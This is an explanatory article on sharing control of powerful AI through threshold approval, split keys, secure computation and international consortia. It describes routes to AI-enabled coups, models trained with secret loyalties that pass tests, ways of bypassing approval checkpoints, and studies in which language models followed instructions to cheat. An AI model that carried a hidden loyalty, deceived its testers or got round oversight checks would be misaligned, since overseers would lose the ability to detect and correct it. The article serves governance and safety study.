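# Sharing control of powerful AI systems: joint approval, international consortia and rules built into chips

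## What it means to share control of a powerful AI system

Shared control of artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement under which no single person, company or government can direct a powerful AI system without the consent of others. A company cheque that needs two signatures and a bank vault that needs two keys apply the same idea. Shared control is meant to prevent a *single controller*, which is one person, small group, company or state that can direct a powerful AI system alone and so take decisions that affect everybody.

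People who share this worry disagree about the remedy. Some want *multi-party authorization*, under which a dangerous use goes ahead only if a set number of parties approve it. Others would build the most capable AI in a *consortium*, an organisation that several states or companies own and govern together, or would write jointly controlled rules into AI chips. Others think power is safer spread among rival developers, each running its own system. They disagree about whether a single joint project would be a safeguard or a target for seizure, and whether a group can decide fast enough. They also disagree about whether the parties to a joint arrangement would act independently, and whether the strongest would accept a refusal from the others.

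### Why obedience moves power to the operator

A president who wants to arrest the opposition needs police to make the arrests, clerks to process the paperwork and soldiers who will not intervene. Any of them may refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on such people. An AI workforce that follows one person's instructions would end that dependence.

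Similarly, an executive who wants a company to build something dangerous has to find engineers willing to do it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of that work at the leading AI developers. According to figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, and Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adopts (cited in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). So fewer people have to agree before something gets built, and fewer are in a position to notice.

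*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. Participants wrote instructions for tasks in which lying paid, such as reporting die rolls and declaring taxable income, and the researchers gave these instructions to human agents and to language models. When the instruction was to cheat outright, the humans carried out roughly 25 to 40% of them, although refusing cost them money, while the models carried out roughly 60 to 95%. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and the stakes in a die roll were a few cents, far lower than in a coup.

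Newer models do refuse some requests that bear more directly on power. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models for help in taking power from somebody else. The models refused 23.6% of these requests on average, and 41.3% when a whole society stood to lose. Across all the power-related requests, refusal rates ranged from 1.0% for the most compliant model to 35.1% for the least compliant. Each request was a single message that named no method, so the figures are weak evidence of how an agent would behave halfway through a long job. More fundamentally, a model's refusals come from its training, and whoever controls the training can try to remove them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and that it is unclear whether military AI can leave room for the same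 kind of disobedience.

All this assumes that the system obeys somebody. Rules about whose orders count do little against a system that escapes everyone's control.

### The basic terms

Suppose five states jointly own a data centre and the AI model that runs in it. A *keyholder* is a party whose approval counts towards allowing an action, such as the minister who enters one state's approval code. A *veto* is the power of one party to stop something that all the others support. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has one over most resolutions. A *threshold rule*, written k-of-n, lets any k of n keyholders act together, but no fewer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of the states could start a training run.

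*Weighted voting* gives members unequal votes, usually according to investment or use, so a state that paid for 40% of the chips might get 40% of the votes. A *supermajority* is a required share of the votes larger than a simple majority, such as two thirds, or six of nine equal votes. Combining the two can give one member an effective veto, even if no rule explicitly grants one. If decisions need two thirds and the state with 40% of the votes opposes one, the other members have only 60% and cannot pass it.

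A *minimal sufficient coalition* is a group that can make an action happen and would lose that ability if any member left. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a company that needs three shares of a signing key to sign a cheque. The president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Three executives form a minimal sufficient coalition, and so do a vice-president and one executive. The president alone also forms one, so the company has a single controller even though the key is divided into shares.

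*Capture* happens when one party gains effective control of a shared arrangement, even if the formal rules still divide control. If four of the five states came to rely on the fifth for electricity and voted as it wished, the fifth would have captured the project with no change to its charter. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a less visible version, in which officials still sign decisions but machine-run infrastructure determines which policies they can choose. There is some evidence that advice alone can do this. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting.

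### The arithmetic of a threshold

Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n keyholders can act together. A group can block action if it leaves fewer than k keyholders outside it, so it needs at least n−k+1 members. Lost keys have the same effect as refusals, so once n−k+1 keys are gone, nobody can act. The number needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to n+1, so each additional approval required to act reduces the number of keyholders needed to block by one.

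With 3-of-5, any three keyholders can act or block action. The system still works if two keys are lost, but not if three are, and a thief who steals two keys can't use the system. With 5-of-5, all five keyholders must agree, so any one can block. A thief needs all five keys, but losing a single key disables the system unless someone can issue a replacement, which gives that person an important role in controlling it.

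Shamir showed how to build such a rule out of mathematics. An older puzzle asked how eleven scientists could lock a cabinet so that any six could open it. Every possible group of five must face at least one padlock it cannot open, which takes 462 padlocks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's method replaces the padlocks with a curve. For a 3-of-5 rule, let D be the secret number, pick a and b at random, and draw

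y = D + ax + bx².

Each keyholder receives one point on the curve, at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Three points fix the curve, and its height at x = 0 is D. Two points are compatible with every possible D, so two keyholders who pool their points learn nothing. (The real scheme uses remainders after division by a prime number, which makes every candidate value exactly equally likely.)

Shamir favoured schemes that require k of 2k−1 pieces, such as 3 of 5, because they tolerate k−1 lost pieces and also k−1 stolen ones. He warned that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group. His cheque-signing machine briefly assembles the whole key, signs, and destroys its copy. This matters for AI because someone who tampered with the machine could keep that copy and never need the other keyholders again.

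### Starting and stopping

Requiring several keyholders to agree before a system can start protects against one who is rash or self-serving. This rule doesn't help once the system is running and doing harm, because most keyholders may ignore the harm or profit from it. Letting any one keyholder stop the system protects against that danger. If a charter required all five members to sign both to start the system and to stop it, one member who gained from the harm could keep it going by refusing to sign.

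*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, calls the two rules "all-of" authority, which gives each party a veto, and "any-of" authority, which lets one qualified party act. All-of is the default, and a designer who wants any-of for some class of action must declare it and specify who qualifies.

The choice matters even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine N people who each estimate the value of a project, with some random error, and go ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is

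1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a project's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, one person will wrongly judge it worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four people who can each start it alone, the chance of a harmful start is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. If the project instead needs all five people, any one of them can block it, and a good project worth +1 would fail 58% of the time. The middle row below extends the calculation to a 3-of-5 rule.

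| Rule for starting | Chance of starting a harmful project | Chance of blocking a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3-of-5 | 3% | 3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.01% | 58% |

The 3-of-5 rule looks far better than either extreme, but the numbers are based on the assumption that the five people err independently, and real keyholders may not. The two columns also need not be weighed equally. A higher threshold makes sense for an action that nobody can undo, because a harmful start does more damage than a delay.

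The right to stop a shared system can also be abused. A state could switch off a shared cyber-defence system just before launching an attack, or threaten to. The rule for restarting therefore matters a lot. If a restart requires the consent of the member who stopped the system, that member can keep it off indefinitely, but if any other member can restart it alone, the stop may last only minutes. One compromise would let any keyholder pause the system for a few days but require three of the five to agree to anything longer.

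### The decisions to share

A few senior people, including chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, still make the most serious decisions at AI companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these decisions include approving a costly training run, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and shutting agents down. It remains unclear which of these decisions the companies commit to having humans make. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

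Training a large model takes a great deal of *compute*, the chips and data centres that AI needs, and the expense leaves time for a vote before training begins. Setting the model's goals includes deciding whose instructions it will follow and what it will refuse, so a party with sole control of this step may not need control of any later one. Releasing the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, is close to irreversible, because anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model, and the parties cannot recall the copies by a later vote.

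Decisions about deployment allow more intermediate options. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes collective procedures ranging from a yes-or-no vote before development begins to binding targets that the finished system must meet. In war, there may be only minutes to decide, so an approval threshold that suits a training run could be unworkable.

The rule for a decision should depend on its effect, because its label can mislead. Switching off a monitoring system starts unmonitored operation, so it belongs under the stricter rule for starting, even though it sounds like stopping something.

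### Power over the rules

Parties can also change the rules themselves, and a list of keyholders does not show who is able to. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers a method for finding out. Its three authors work at Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu, and write about automated systems that take consequential actions, such as releasing a payment. The analyst picks one concrete action and lists every route to it, including software updates, key replacement, emergency overrides and disabling safeguards. For each route, the analyst notes whose decisions it requires, counting parties under common control as one. The analyst then removes any group that contains a smaller group able to do the same thing, which leaves the minimal sufficient coalitions.

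Wu and colleagues use the example of a device that produces digital signatures. Party C issues commands, party B runs a checkpoint that accepts or refuses each one, and B's equipment signs if the command is accepted. This gives B a veto on the ordinary path. But party A controls software updates and can install maintenance software that signs without passing the checkpoint. The minimal sufficient coalitions are therefore C with B, and A alone. Because B can block C but not A, Wu and colleagues treat every veto as relative to a particular path.

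A party can defeat a checkpoint by going round it, rewriting the rule it applies, supplying everything it requires, or forcing it to stop refusing. Wu and colleagues found the second and third of these in the design of their own company's signing device. Signing normally needs five parties: the host computer, the user, an online service, the checkpoint and a secure chip. The checkpoint recognises the user and the online service by stored certificates, which the host computer can overwrite, and the analysts found no separate approval step for doing so. A host that installs its own certificates can supply both approvals itself, which cuts the required parties from five to three, though it still cannot sign alone. The finding comes from source code and design documents and assumes that the five parties are separately controlled, so it does not establish what a device in use would allow. The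 method also depends on a complete list of routes to a signature, and omitting one recovery procedure can change the result.

In shared control of AI, the power to amend a threshold, replace a keyholder's key or disable a safeguard counts as power to act. If a charter requires four of five members to deploy a model but only three to amend the charter, three members can in effect deploy the model by amending the charter first. A member of a consortium that keeps a full copy of the weights and owns enough compute to run them can also use the model alone, whatever threshold governs the shared data centre.

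## The case for requiring several people's approval

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a detailed case for multi-party authorization. They argue that one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to try this. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk for the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". So the argument rests on how such a coup would work and whether requiring more people's approval would hinder it.

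### How AI could help someone seize power

An AI workforce could end up openly loyal to whoever heads the institution without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a hostile rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state commands the armed forces, so has a respectable reason to ask for obedience, and the threat of war leaves little time to argue. Davidson thinks current law might allow the US military to program its robots simply to follow the president.

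AI could also be made secretly loyal to one person. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI, and orders it to build a new model that passes every test but serves the executive. That model helps to train its successor to have the same loyalty, and a few generations later the army installs one of the later models in its drones. In 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still crude, and that building it into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. Automated research would make it easier by removing the people who might notice. Military coups tend to succeed by convincing soldiers that the matter is already settled, so Davidson thinks a secretly loyal tenth of the force could be enough if the rest did nothing.

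A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. An executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity, and a president by citing national security. Either could then use the model to hack the army's existing weapons, design new ones, or plan a campaign against the courts and the legislature.

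These dangers reinforce one another. Openly obedient AI is the obvious tool for inserting secret loyalties, and outsiders with weaker AI may be unable to find them. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then. Such AI may arrive soon. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams, or dramatically speed it up, as soon as early 2027.

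### Whose approval, and for what

For autonomous weapons, Forethought offers two designs. An army could keep its chain of command and put each small group of weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large force could act as one body, but only on orders that several officers had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The report gives no numbers, but if Davidson is right that a tenth of the force might be enough, no officer in the first design should command close to a tenth. He also suggests dividing control between AI systems. One company's model could operate a robot while a rival company's model could shut it down.

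Much dangerous research inside an AI company looks like ordinary research. Forethought suggests that models could decline to help with it until several named people had signed off. Projects that use a lot of compute would need more signatures and a closer review, because they are more likely to produce a model with a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect, or a powerful model with no guardrails. Access to any existing model without guardrails could also require several people's permission.

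Under *separation of duties*, different teams would control different stages of training. Forethought wants these to be human teams even after AI can do all of the work. Davidson explains that the teams need to be kept separate because people who shape a model's goals can train it to pass the tests for hidden loyalties if they can read the test code. Several people would also review all the code used in development. Once training ends, the company would compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several safe places. Checking the weights against the fingerprint would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty that was already there when training finished. Anthropic has since built a prototype that checks whether a model's live outputs come from a particular set of weights.

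Contracts could extend the same principle to governments. Forethought wants agreements under which the company and the government can each veto especially dangerous projects or deployments. It considers this a particularly promising remedy, because contracts are fairly easy to put in place and would address a large part of the risk. A president would then need a company's consent to get military AI that obeyed only the president, and a company would need the government's consent to develop weapons. Two vetoes are no help when the president and the chief executive want the same thing, however. Davidson also expects that a handful of companies would bargain from a weak position if the executive branch demanded models without guardrails. (The same report advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers require it.)

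### Why a removable safeguard might still help

A leader powerful enough to order a coup may also be able to scrap the approval rules first. Forethought accepts that many of its remedies have this weakness but still expects them to reduce the risk substantially.

One reason to require several people's approval is that many people would take power if it fell into their hands but would never set out to get it. Requiring an executive to collect four signatures removes the temptation that comes with sole command of a vast AI workforce. Davidson expects company leaders to expand their power gradually, but he thinks some may refuse to do something as blatant as ordering a secret loyalty. This is a guess about character that nobody has tested on people in that position.

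Removing an approval requirement is also difficult, and other people can see it happen. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and people who share in a decision may fight to keep that power. Forethought adds that if a safeguard barely slows the work, the leader has no innocent excuse for dropping it. If that is right, making approvals quick also makes the requirement harder to remove.

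The last reason is that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. Even a powerful leader might accept a rule that binds everyone rather than risk living under a rival's dictatorship. This reason weakens as it becomes clear who is ahead, which is a good argument for agreeing on the rules early. None of the three reasons would do much to stop a patient planner who has allies in the right posts.

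### Costs, and committees that seize power

Forethought concedes that its security measures could slow work down and create legal risks, and that overcautious rules are easier for a power-seeker to remove. It also acknowledges that good and bad research can look identical. Auditors who look for secret loyalties in AI models have to build models that have them, so a rule against all such work would also block the audits. In these cases, Forethought leans towards allowing the work, logging it, and later checking it against the person's official duties.

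The pressure to work quickly already affects who reviews code. In its 2025 account of its security measures, Anthropic reports that it requires extra reviews for some code changes and uses Claude to help review routine ones, mainly in less sensitive files, so that engineers aren't held up. If the practice spread to sensitive files, whoever controlled the reviewing model could control the second approval.

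A more basic problem is that an approving group can seize power itself. Rules for AI will have gaps, and one way to fill them is to appoint a committee to interpret the rules and train AI systems to defer to it. Forethought warns that such a committee could stage a coup. Supreme courts interpret the law today without posing this danger because soldiers would ignore a court that awarded itself the presidency, whereas fully deferential AI would obey a committee that did the same. Similarly, a 3-of-5 rule for military orders protects against one rogue officer but lets any three who agree control the army. Forethought tentatively suggests having the AI predict what the committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith, though it admits that this is less well defined.

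Another drawback of the court veto is that AI which enforces the law too faithfully might lock in too much. Davidson agreed with this when AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain.

### Dividing a key

A rule that requires signatures works only if people respect it, but cryptography can make some of these rules much harder to ignore. A company can encrypt its model weights so that a thief who copies the file gets only unreadable data. It can then divide the decryption key among several keyholders with Shamir's method, in which each keyholder has one point on a curve and the key is the curve's height at x = 0.

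For a 2-of-3 rule, the curve is a straight line. Take 7 as a toy key, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The three keyholders get its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

Any two of them can now find the key:

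- Shares 10 and 2: the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from x = 1 gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- Shares 2 and 5: the slope is 5 − 2 = 3. Two steps back from x = 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7.
- Shares 10 and 5: the difference is −5, which equals 6, over two steps. The slope is again 3, and 10 − 3 = 7.

One share alone does not help someone find the key, because the first keyholder's share of 10 fits all eleven possible keys. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. A real key has dozens of digits, but the reasoning is the same.

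The method requires the keyholders to trust whoever draws the line, because that person knows the key and has to forget it. Keyholders can also lie. If the second keyholder hands in 3 instead of 2, combining it with the first share gives a key of 6, and the weights stay locked. But the liar knows that adding 1 to that share lowers the result by 1, so on seeing the 6 they can work out that the real key is 7, while the honest keyholder still doesn't know it. Extensions of Shamir's method let keyholders check one another's shares.

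A bigger problem, as with Shamir's cheque-signing machine, is that someone may keep a copy. Ordinary chips need the weights in readable form, so once the keyholders unlock the weights, whoever hosts the machine may be able to copy them. A divided key protects a model in storage, but it may control only the first use. Any plan to split a model's weights between states has the same problem if one machine has to put them back together.

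### Computing without reassembling the secret

*Secure multi-party computation* avoids this by having the parties calculate with their shares of each number, without ever putting the secret back together. Suppose a second secret, 2, lies on the line 2 + 5x, so that its shares are 7, 1 and 6. Each party adds its own two shares, which gives 6, 3 and 0 modulo 11. These lie on a line whose height at x = 0 is 9, so the parties can find the sum of 7 and 2 without anyone seeing either number.

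Multiplying shares is harder than adding them because the results lie on a parabola rather than a straight line, so finding the answer takes three points instead of two. The parties must exchange messages to get back to a straight line before they can multiply again. A language model does billions of multiplications for every *token* (a word or fragment of a word) it produces, though systems can batch many of these together. Steps that aren't simple multiplication, such as turning scores into proportions, need several rounds of messages and account for most of the overhead.

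Requiring every party to take part in a model's computation is attractive for shared control because the model runs only while all of them consent. Any party can stop it at any token by withdrawing.

In 2026, the overhead of computing on split or encrypted data is still far too high for leading models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and similar networks this way. The largest model run under full protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and has not grown since. Public models have passed a trillion parameters. PUMA, which splits the work among three parties, needs about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Das and colleagues put it at 164 seconds, excluding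 the time spent on the prompt.

A 70-billion-parameter model ordinarily takes tens of milliseconds per token. Das and colleagues project that it would take about 27 minutes per token with PUMA's method, or more than nine days for a 500-token answer. The fastest method would take about two minutes per token, or 16 hours for the same answer, but it also needs a separate dealer to supply about 1.4 terabytes of single-use keys, which would take around 20 minutes to deliver even on a fast local network. These figures are extrapolated from smaller models, but the slowdown of three to five orders of magnitude is too large for modest errors to matter.

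Recent improvements are small by comparison. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a two-party system that runs a small model about 26% faster than the previous best. Adding parties increases the delay. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that it rose from under a second with two parties to several seconds with five.

Much of this research also serves a different purpose, which is to hide a customer's prompt from the company that holds the weights. Shared control requires splitting the weights themselves, and that makes the multiplications take more computation. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol, even if it snoops on what it receives. Rival states could hardly assume that of one another, and protecting against parties that break the protocol takes considerably more computation. Faster methods exist, such as shuffling the weights instead of encrypting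 them, but Das and colleagues note that attackers have recovered weights from such schemes. For now, a group that wants to run a leading model together has to trust either the host or hardware that hides the weights from the host.

### Rules for access to the weights

Some companies already use joint approval. In its July 2023 post *Frontier model security*, Anthropic recommended that no employee of an AI developer have standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a reason, and get it for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way and that small AI laboratories could too.

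By May 2025 Anthropic had automated a two-person approval rule for access to its own model weights. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, write a justification and get approval from a second person at the time of the request, and the permission then expires. The rule is part of the company's ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections.

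The two-person rule makes it harder to steal weights through one hijacked account, but it offers much less assurance against the people Forethought worries about. In May 2025 Anthropic also revised the standard to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company's definition covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Those are the people who use the two-person rule, so Anthropic applies the rule to them without claiming that its defences would hold if they turned against it. Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as work still to do, and Wu and colleagues would count a bypass as a separate way to act.

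An approval rule for a developer's employees also does not bind the owner of the data center where the system runs. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* makes the related argument that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate espionage has to cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Theft is also only part of the danger. Davidson points out that giving a model a secret loyalty requires the ability to change it, which calls for different defences from those that prevent copying. Anthropic's code reviews provide some of these defences. By January 2027, the company also aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. That would help to catch a plotting insider, but it would not give anyone the power to veto what they do.

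The Anthropic policy recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every leading developer have controls strong enough to stop even its CEO from getting around the rules on internal use. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

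## The case for a jointly owned international project

An approval rule inside one AI company does not constrain its competitors or a government that builds its own system. Some people therefore want several states to build the most capable AI together through a jointly owned consortium. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes such a plan in enough detail that readers can check its arithmetic. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than even expert humans can. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium of states that built the first global network of communications satellites.

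### Why states might build it together

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI, even a short one, and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

A monopoly would make it easier to stop and check whether the newest AI system is safe, because there would be no close rivals to carry on in the meantime. MacAskill's main concern is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months during one could be hugely valuable. By then AI systems could do safety research themselves, so a month's delay would allow far more of it than a month's delay today. A single project could also choose which uses to develop first and which to ban, and would have only one set of model weights to guard. These benefits depend on the monopoly lasting,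 and MacAskill admits that his coalition is less likely than a UN project to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

The members' distrust of one another would limit the leading country. Each government would fear that another might use the project against it, so each would demand checks. MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a coalition is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. Suppose that one leader in ten would seize absolute power given the chance, and that a coalition has nine leaders whose characters are independent. The chance that five or more of them would seize power is about 1 in 1,100. But this calculation gives each leader one vote. In MacAskill's plan the United States has 52% of the votes, so it can decide anything that needs only a simple majority, and the protection has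 to come from decisions that need more than that.

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that a great deal depends on who governs the first AGI project. Its board would decide what the AGI obeys. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from catching up, which would make it a de facto world government. They think a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could take it over first. But that government would act in haste and probably without partners, so they would rather have a multinational arrangement ready.

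MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because they doubt that the United States would give up so much power. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multinational project. Finally, they argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion is a gain of only about one. By this measure, excluding more than seven billion people is a small loss, though those people may disagree. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these conclusions weakly, and say only that the prospect of a world government makes such features more desirable.

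### Members and their obligations

The plan has nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it off the list to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could each join later as ordinary members. He admits that the list is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

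Members would contribute money, goods or services and receive a share of the profits. They could train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations only if the project approved and could verify that the model would not be able to automate AI research. The project's monopoly would therefore not cover every large model, since a member could still get permission to train one for medicine. Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. These countries would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing.

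The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any they would otherwise do. MacAskill accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner, but thinks it is worth it because a developer that is far ahead has room to slow down later. He also thinks the opportunity is limited, because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may be unwilling to put that much into one project. Outspending private companies is already expensive. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American companies will probably make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure.

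### Counting the votes

Countries vote in proportion to their equity. The United States gets 52%, and the other eight founders share 15%, or just under 2% each on average. MacAskill reserves 10% for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally between them and half according to population. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies' shares carry no votes.

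A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States can settle them alone. MacAskill intends this. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives the core idea as letting the United States "call the shots day to day" while its partners influence a small number of decisions. In the draft treaty, the major decisions are:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the document that sets the AI's goals, which should rule out loyalty to any one country or person
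- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to companies
- whether to turn away a country or company that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- how to enforce the agreement
- amendments to the treaty

A policy on how to scale up safely would also need a supermajority. The list of supermajority decisions leaves out starting a training run and deciding who may use a new model inside the project before deployment. Exclusive early access is one of the routes to a coup that Forethought worries about elsewhere, and under these rules the United States could grant itself that access.

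MacAskill gives two different rules for major decisions. The main text requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could block any major decision, because everyone else combined has only 48% of the votes. Any four founders could also block one. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes, which leaves the eight other founders much weaker. Together they have 15% of the votes, less than half of the third needed to block a decision. If other countries bought the whole 23% and sided with the United States, they would have 75% between them and could overrule all eight.

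The United States might not even need those allies. If companies buy the whole 23%, and the project counts only shares that carry votes, the United States has 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. It reaches exactly two thirds (52/78) when 22% of the shares carry no votes. MacAskill does not make clear whether the 10% reserved for countries in good standing would carry votes. If it does not, companies need to buy only 12% for the United States to pass major decisions alone.

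| Shares without votes | US share of the vote | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| The reserved 10% | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
| The 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Both | 77.6% | None |

The same thing could happen on the project's first day. The 23% goes on sale in stages, and if unsold shares don't count, the United States starts with 52 of 77 votes. Under the draft treaty, it could then amend the treaty by itself.

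All of this depends on counting only voting shares. If the project required two thirds of all equity, and companies bought the 23%, the United States would have 52% and the other founders could block it by voting together. MacAskill doesn't specify which method he means. Putting the six-of-nine rule back into the treaty would solve the problem under either method, because that rule counts countries rather than shares. He expects to be wrong about many specifics, so leaving the rule out may be a slip, but without it the partners' consent may not be needed.

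### Kill switches and split weights

Voting rights are of little use if the United States creates AGI and then takes over the data centres. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, partly to make the project more attractive to the US government and partly because electricity is cheaper there. MacAskill therefore adds two physical safeguards.

The first is a kill switch in the data centres that the leaders of all the founding members could access. He doesn't say how many leaders would have to agree to use it. If one is enough, New Zealand could shut down a trillion-dollar project, or threaten to do so during a trade dispute. If all nine must agree, the United States could veto its use, even though the switch is meant to stop the United States. Requiring any three founders to agree would avoid both problems. But a government that controls the building may be able to disconnect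 the switch before anyone uses it, and shutting down only the data centres abroad would leave the United States with half the project's chips.

MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse the kill switches. He passes on a milder suggestion from his colleague Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. If those fractions matched the founders' equity, the eight partners could destroy 15 of every 67 chips, or 22%. Destroying them in protest would be expensive, but the United States would still have most of the computing power.

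The second safeguard is to encrypt the model weights and split the key between the nine founders, so that any six can decrypt them and any four can keep them locked. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, while six of the other eight could do so without it. That is a lot to ask of a country that is paying for more than half of the project. A weighted split could make it more acceptable. If the United States held four key shares, each partner held one, and decryption took nine of the twelve, the United States would still need five partners, but the other eight would be one share short without it. The drawback is that they could no longer recover the model if the United States left.

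MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible". As with any divided key, whoever hosts the running model may be able to copy it. The draft treaty includes neither split weights nor kill switches. It would even allow all the chips to be in the United States, since it puts half there and the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries".

### Why the United States might join

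Partners would share the cost and could promise the United States first claim on chips and chip-making machines. MacAskill also expects an international project to attract researchers who would hesitate to help one country dominate the world. These include Americans, especially under a president they dislike. He thinks the researchers would also accept strict security more willingly.

MacAskill also lists threats the partners could make. They could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on it. They could also threaten to start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. In the extreme, some countries might threaten to attack data centres. He suggests that the other democracies form a bloc first and then negotiate with Washington.

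This bargaining would work best if American leaders believed that an intelligence explosion was close, because the project would then be worth much more to everyone. MacAskill thinks it more likely that they will see AI as something like electricity or the internet. The bloc may also meet resistance before it can start negotiating. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. According to the draft, which Reuters reported in August 2026, countries that sign the agreement cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Brookings also thinks Washington might restrict chip exports or use its security relationships to discourage an independent effort. It advises against using Europe's and Asia's own strengths in the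 supply chain as weapons.

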